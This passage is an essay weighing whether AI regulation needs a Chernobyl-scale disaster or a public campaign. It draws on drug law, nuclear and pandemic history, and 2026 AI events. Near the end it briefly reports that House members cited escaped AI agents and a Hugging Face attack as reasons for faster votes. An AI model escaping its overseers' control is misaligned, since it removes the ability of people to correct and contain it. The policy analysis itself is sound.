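The unnamed AI chief executive who spoke to Russell also told him that governments will not regulate AI properly until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers this the best case, because otherwise governments will do nothing until something much worse happens. Russell told Gilman that such a disaster might be a cyberattack on a power grid or the banks, much like the disaster Hinton predicts. He said Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars. In February 2026 he expressed a similar view to NDTV about what would make world leaders act.

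American drug law is a good example in the executive's favour. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. Then news broke of the thalidomide disaster in Europe and of the official who had kept the drug off the American market. Congress passed a stronger version of the bill within three months.

Chernobyl itself is a weaker example of public alarm bringing government action. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments had adopted two conventions promising to warn and help each other after nuclear accidents. But they did not agree on binding safety standards for reactors, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until 2000. The United States had been licensing nuclear power stations since the 1950s, long before any reactor disaster of that size.

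A much larger disaster doesn't guarantee strong rules either. Russell told Gilman that COVID-19 killed 20 million people, 5,000 times his figure for Chernobyl. Governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out of it. People also have to agree on what caused a disaster. If AI agents caused a blackout in a city, a president might blame foreign hackers and tell American companies to build stronger AI as a defence.

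The ozone treaty is the best evidence that governments can act before a catastrophe. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that they can do so with AI too, at least briefly. The executive's view that only a disaster can bring regulation is also convenient for people in the industry, because it gives those who believe it an excuse not to push for regulation now.

### Can a campaign do it instead?

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, argues that public concern drives government action, "not the other way around". His *Effective AI Outreach* credits campaigns against nuclear weapons with helping bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. On this view, a campaign can make an issue prominent enough to force governments to act without a catastrophe. His own evidence on AI is a pilot study of 100 people that measured their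 attitudes, but not their actions or any government's.

His nuclear examples support his argument less clearly than he suggests. By the time of the test ban, campaigners could point to the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier, in which the superpowers had nearly gone to war, and to years of reports that fallout was getting into children's milk.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a better test because no disaster prompted it. In June 1982 it brought perhaps a million people to a rally in New York, and the following year the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favour of a freeze, but no freeze followed. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. He later signed a missile treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to it.

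A new American group called Irreplaceable has modeled itself on this movement. In early December 2026 it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all development of the most advanced AI, the Associated Press reports. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. The freeze movement shows that such a campaign can make a subject hard to ignore, but that politicians may respond with only a resolution.

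Neither theory fully fits the events of 2026. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, unlike Chernobyl, yet it led to a bill within two days, and in September ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they asked for faster votes on pending bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Campaigners had warned of such incidents for years, which made the attack easier to understand. But neither the attack nor the campaigns had led to a federal safety law.

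Kefauver's bill suggests that campaigners can usefully push for specific rules before the next incident. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the most important new rule in the 1962 law required companies to prove their drugs worked. That rule was included largely because reformers had been asking for it before the scandal. After a disaster, politicians tend to take up whatever bill is ready, and in December 2026 the bills on AI ranged from a reporting rule to a permanent ban.
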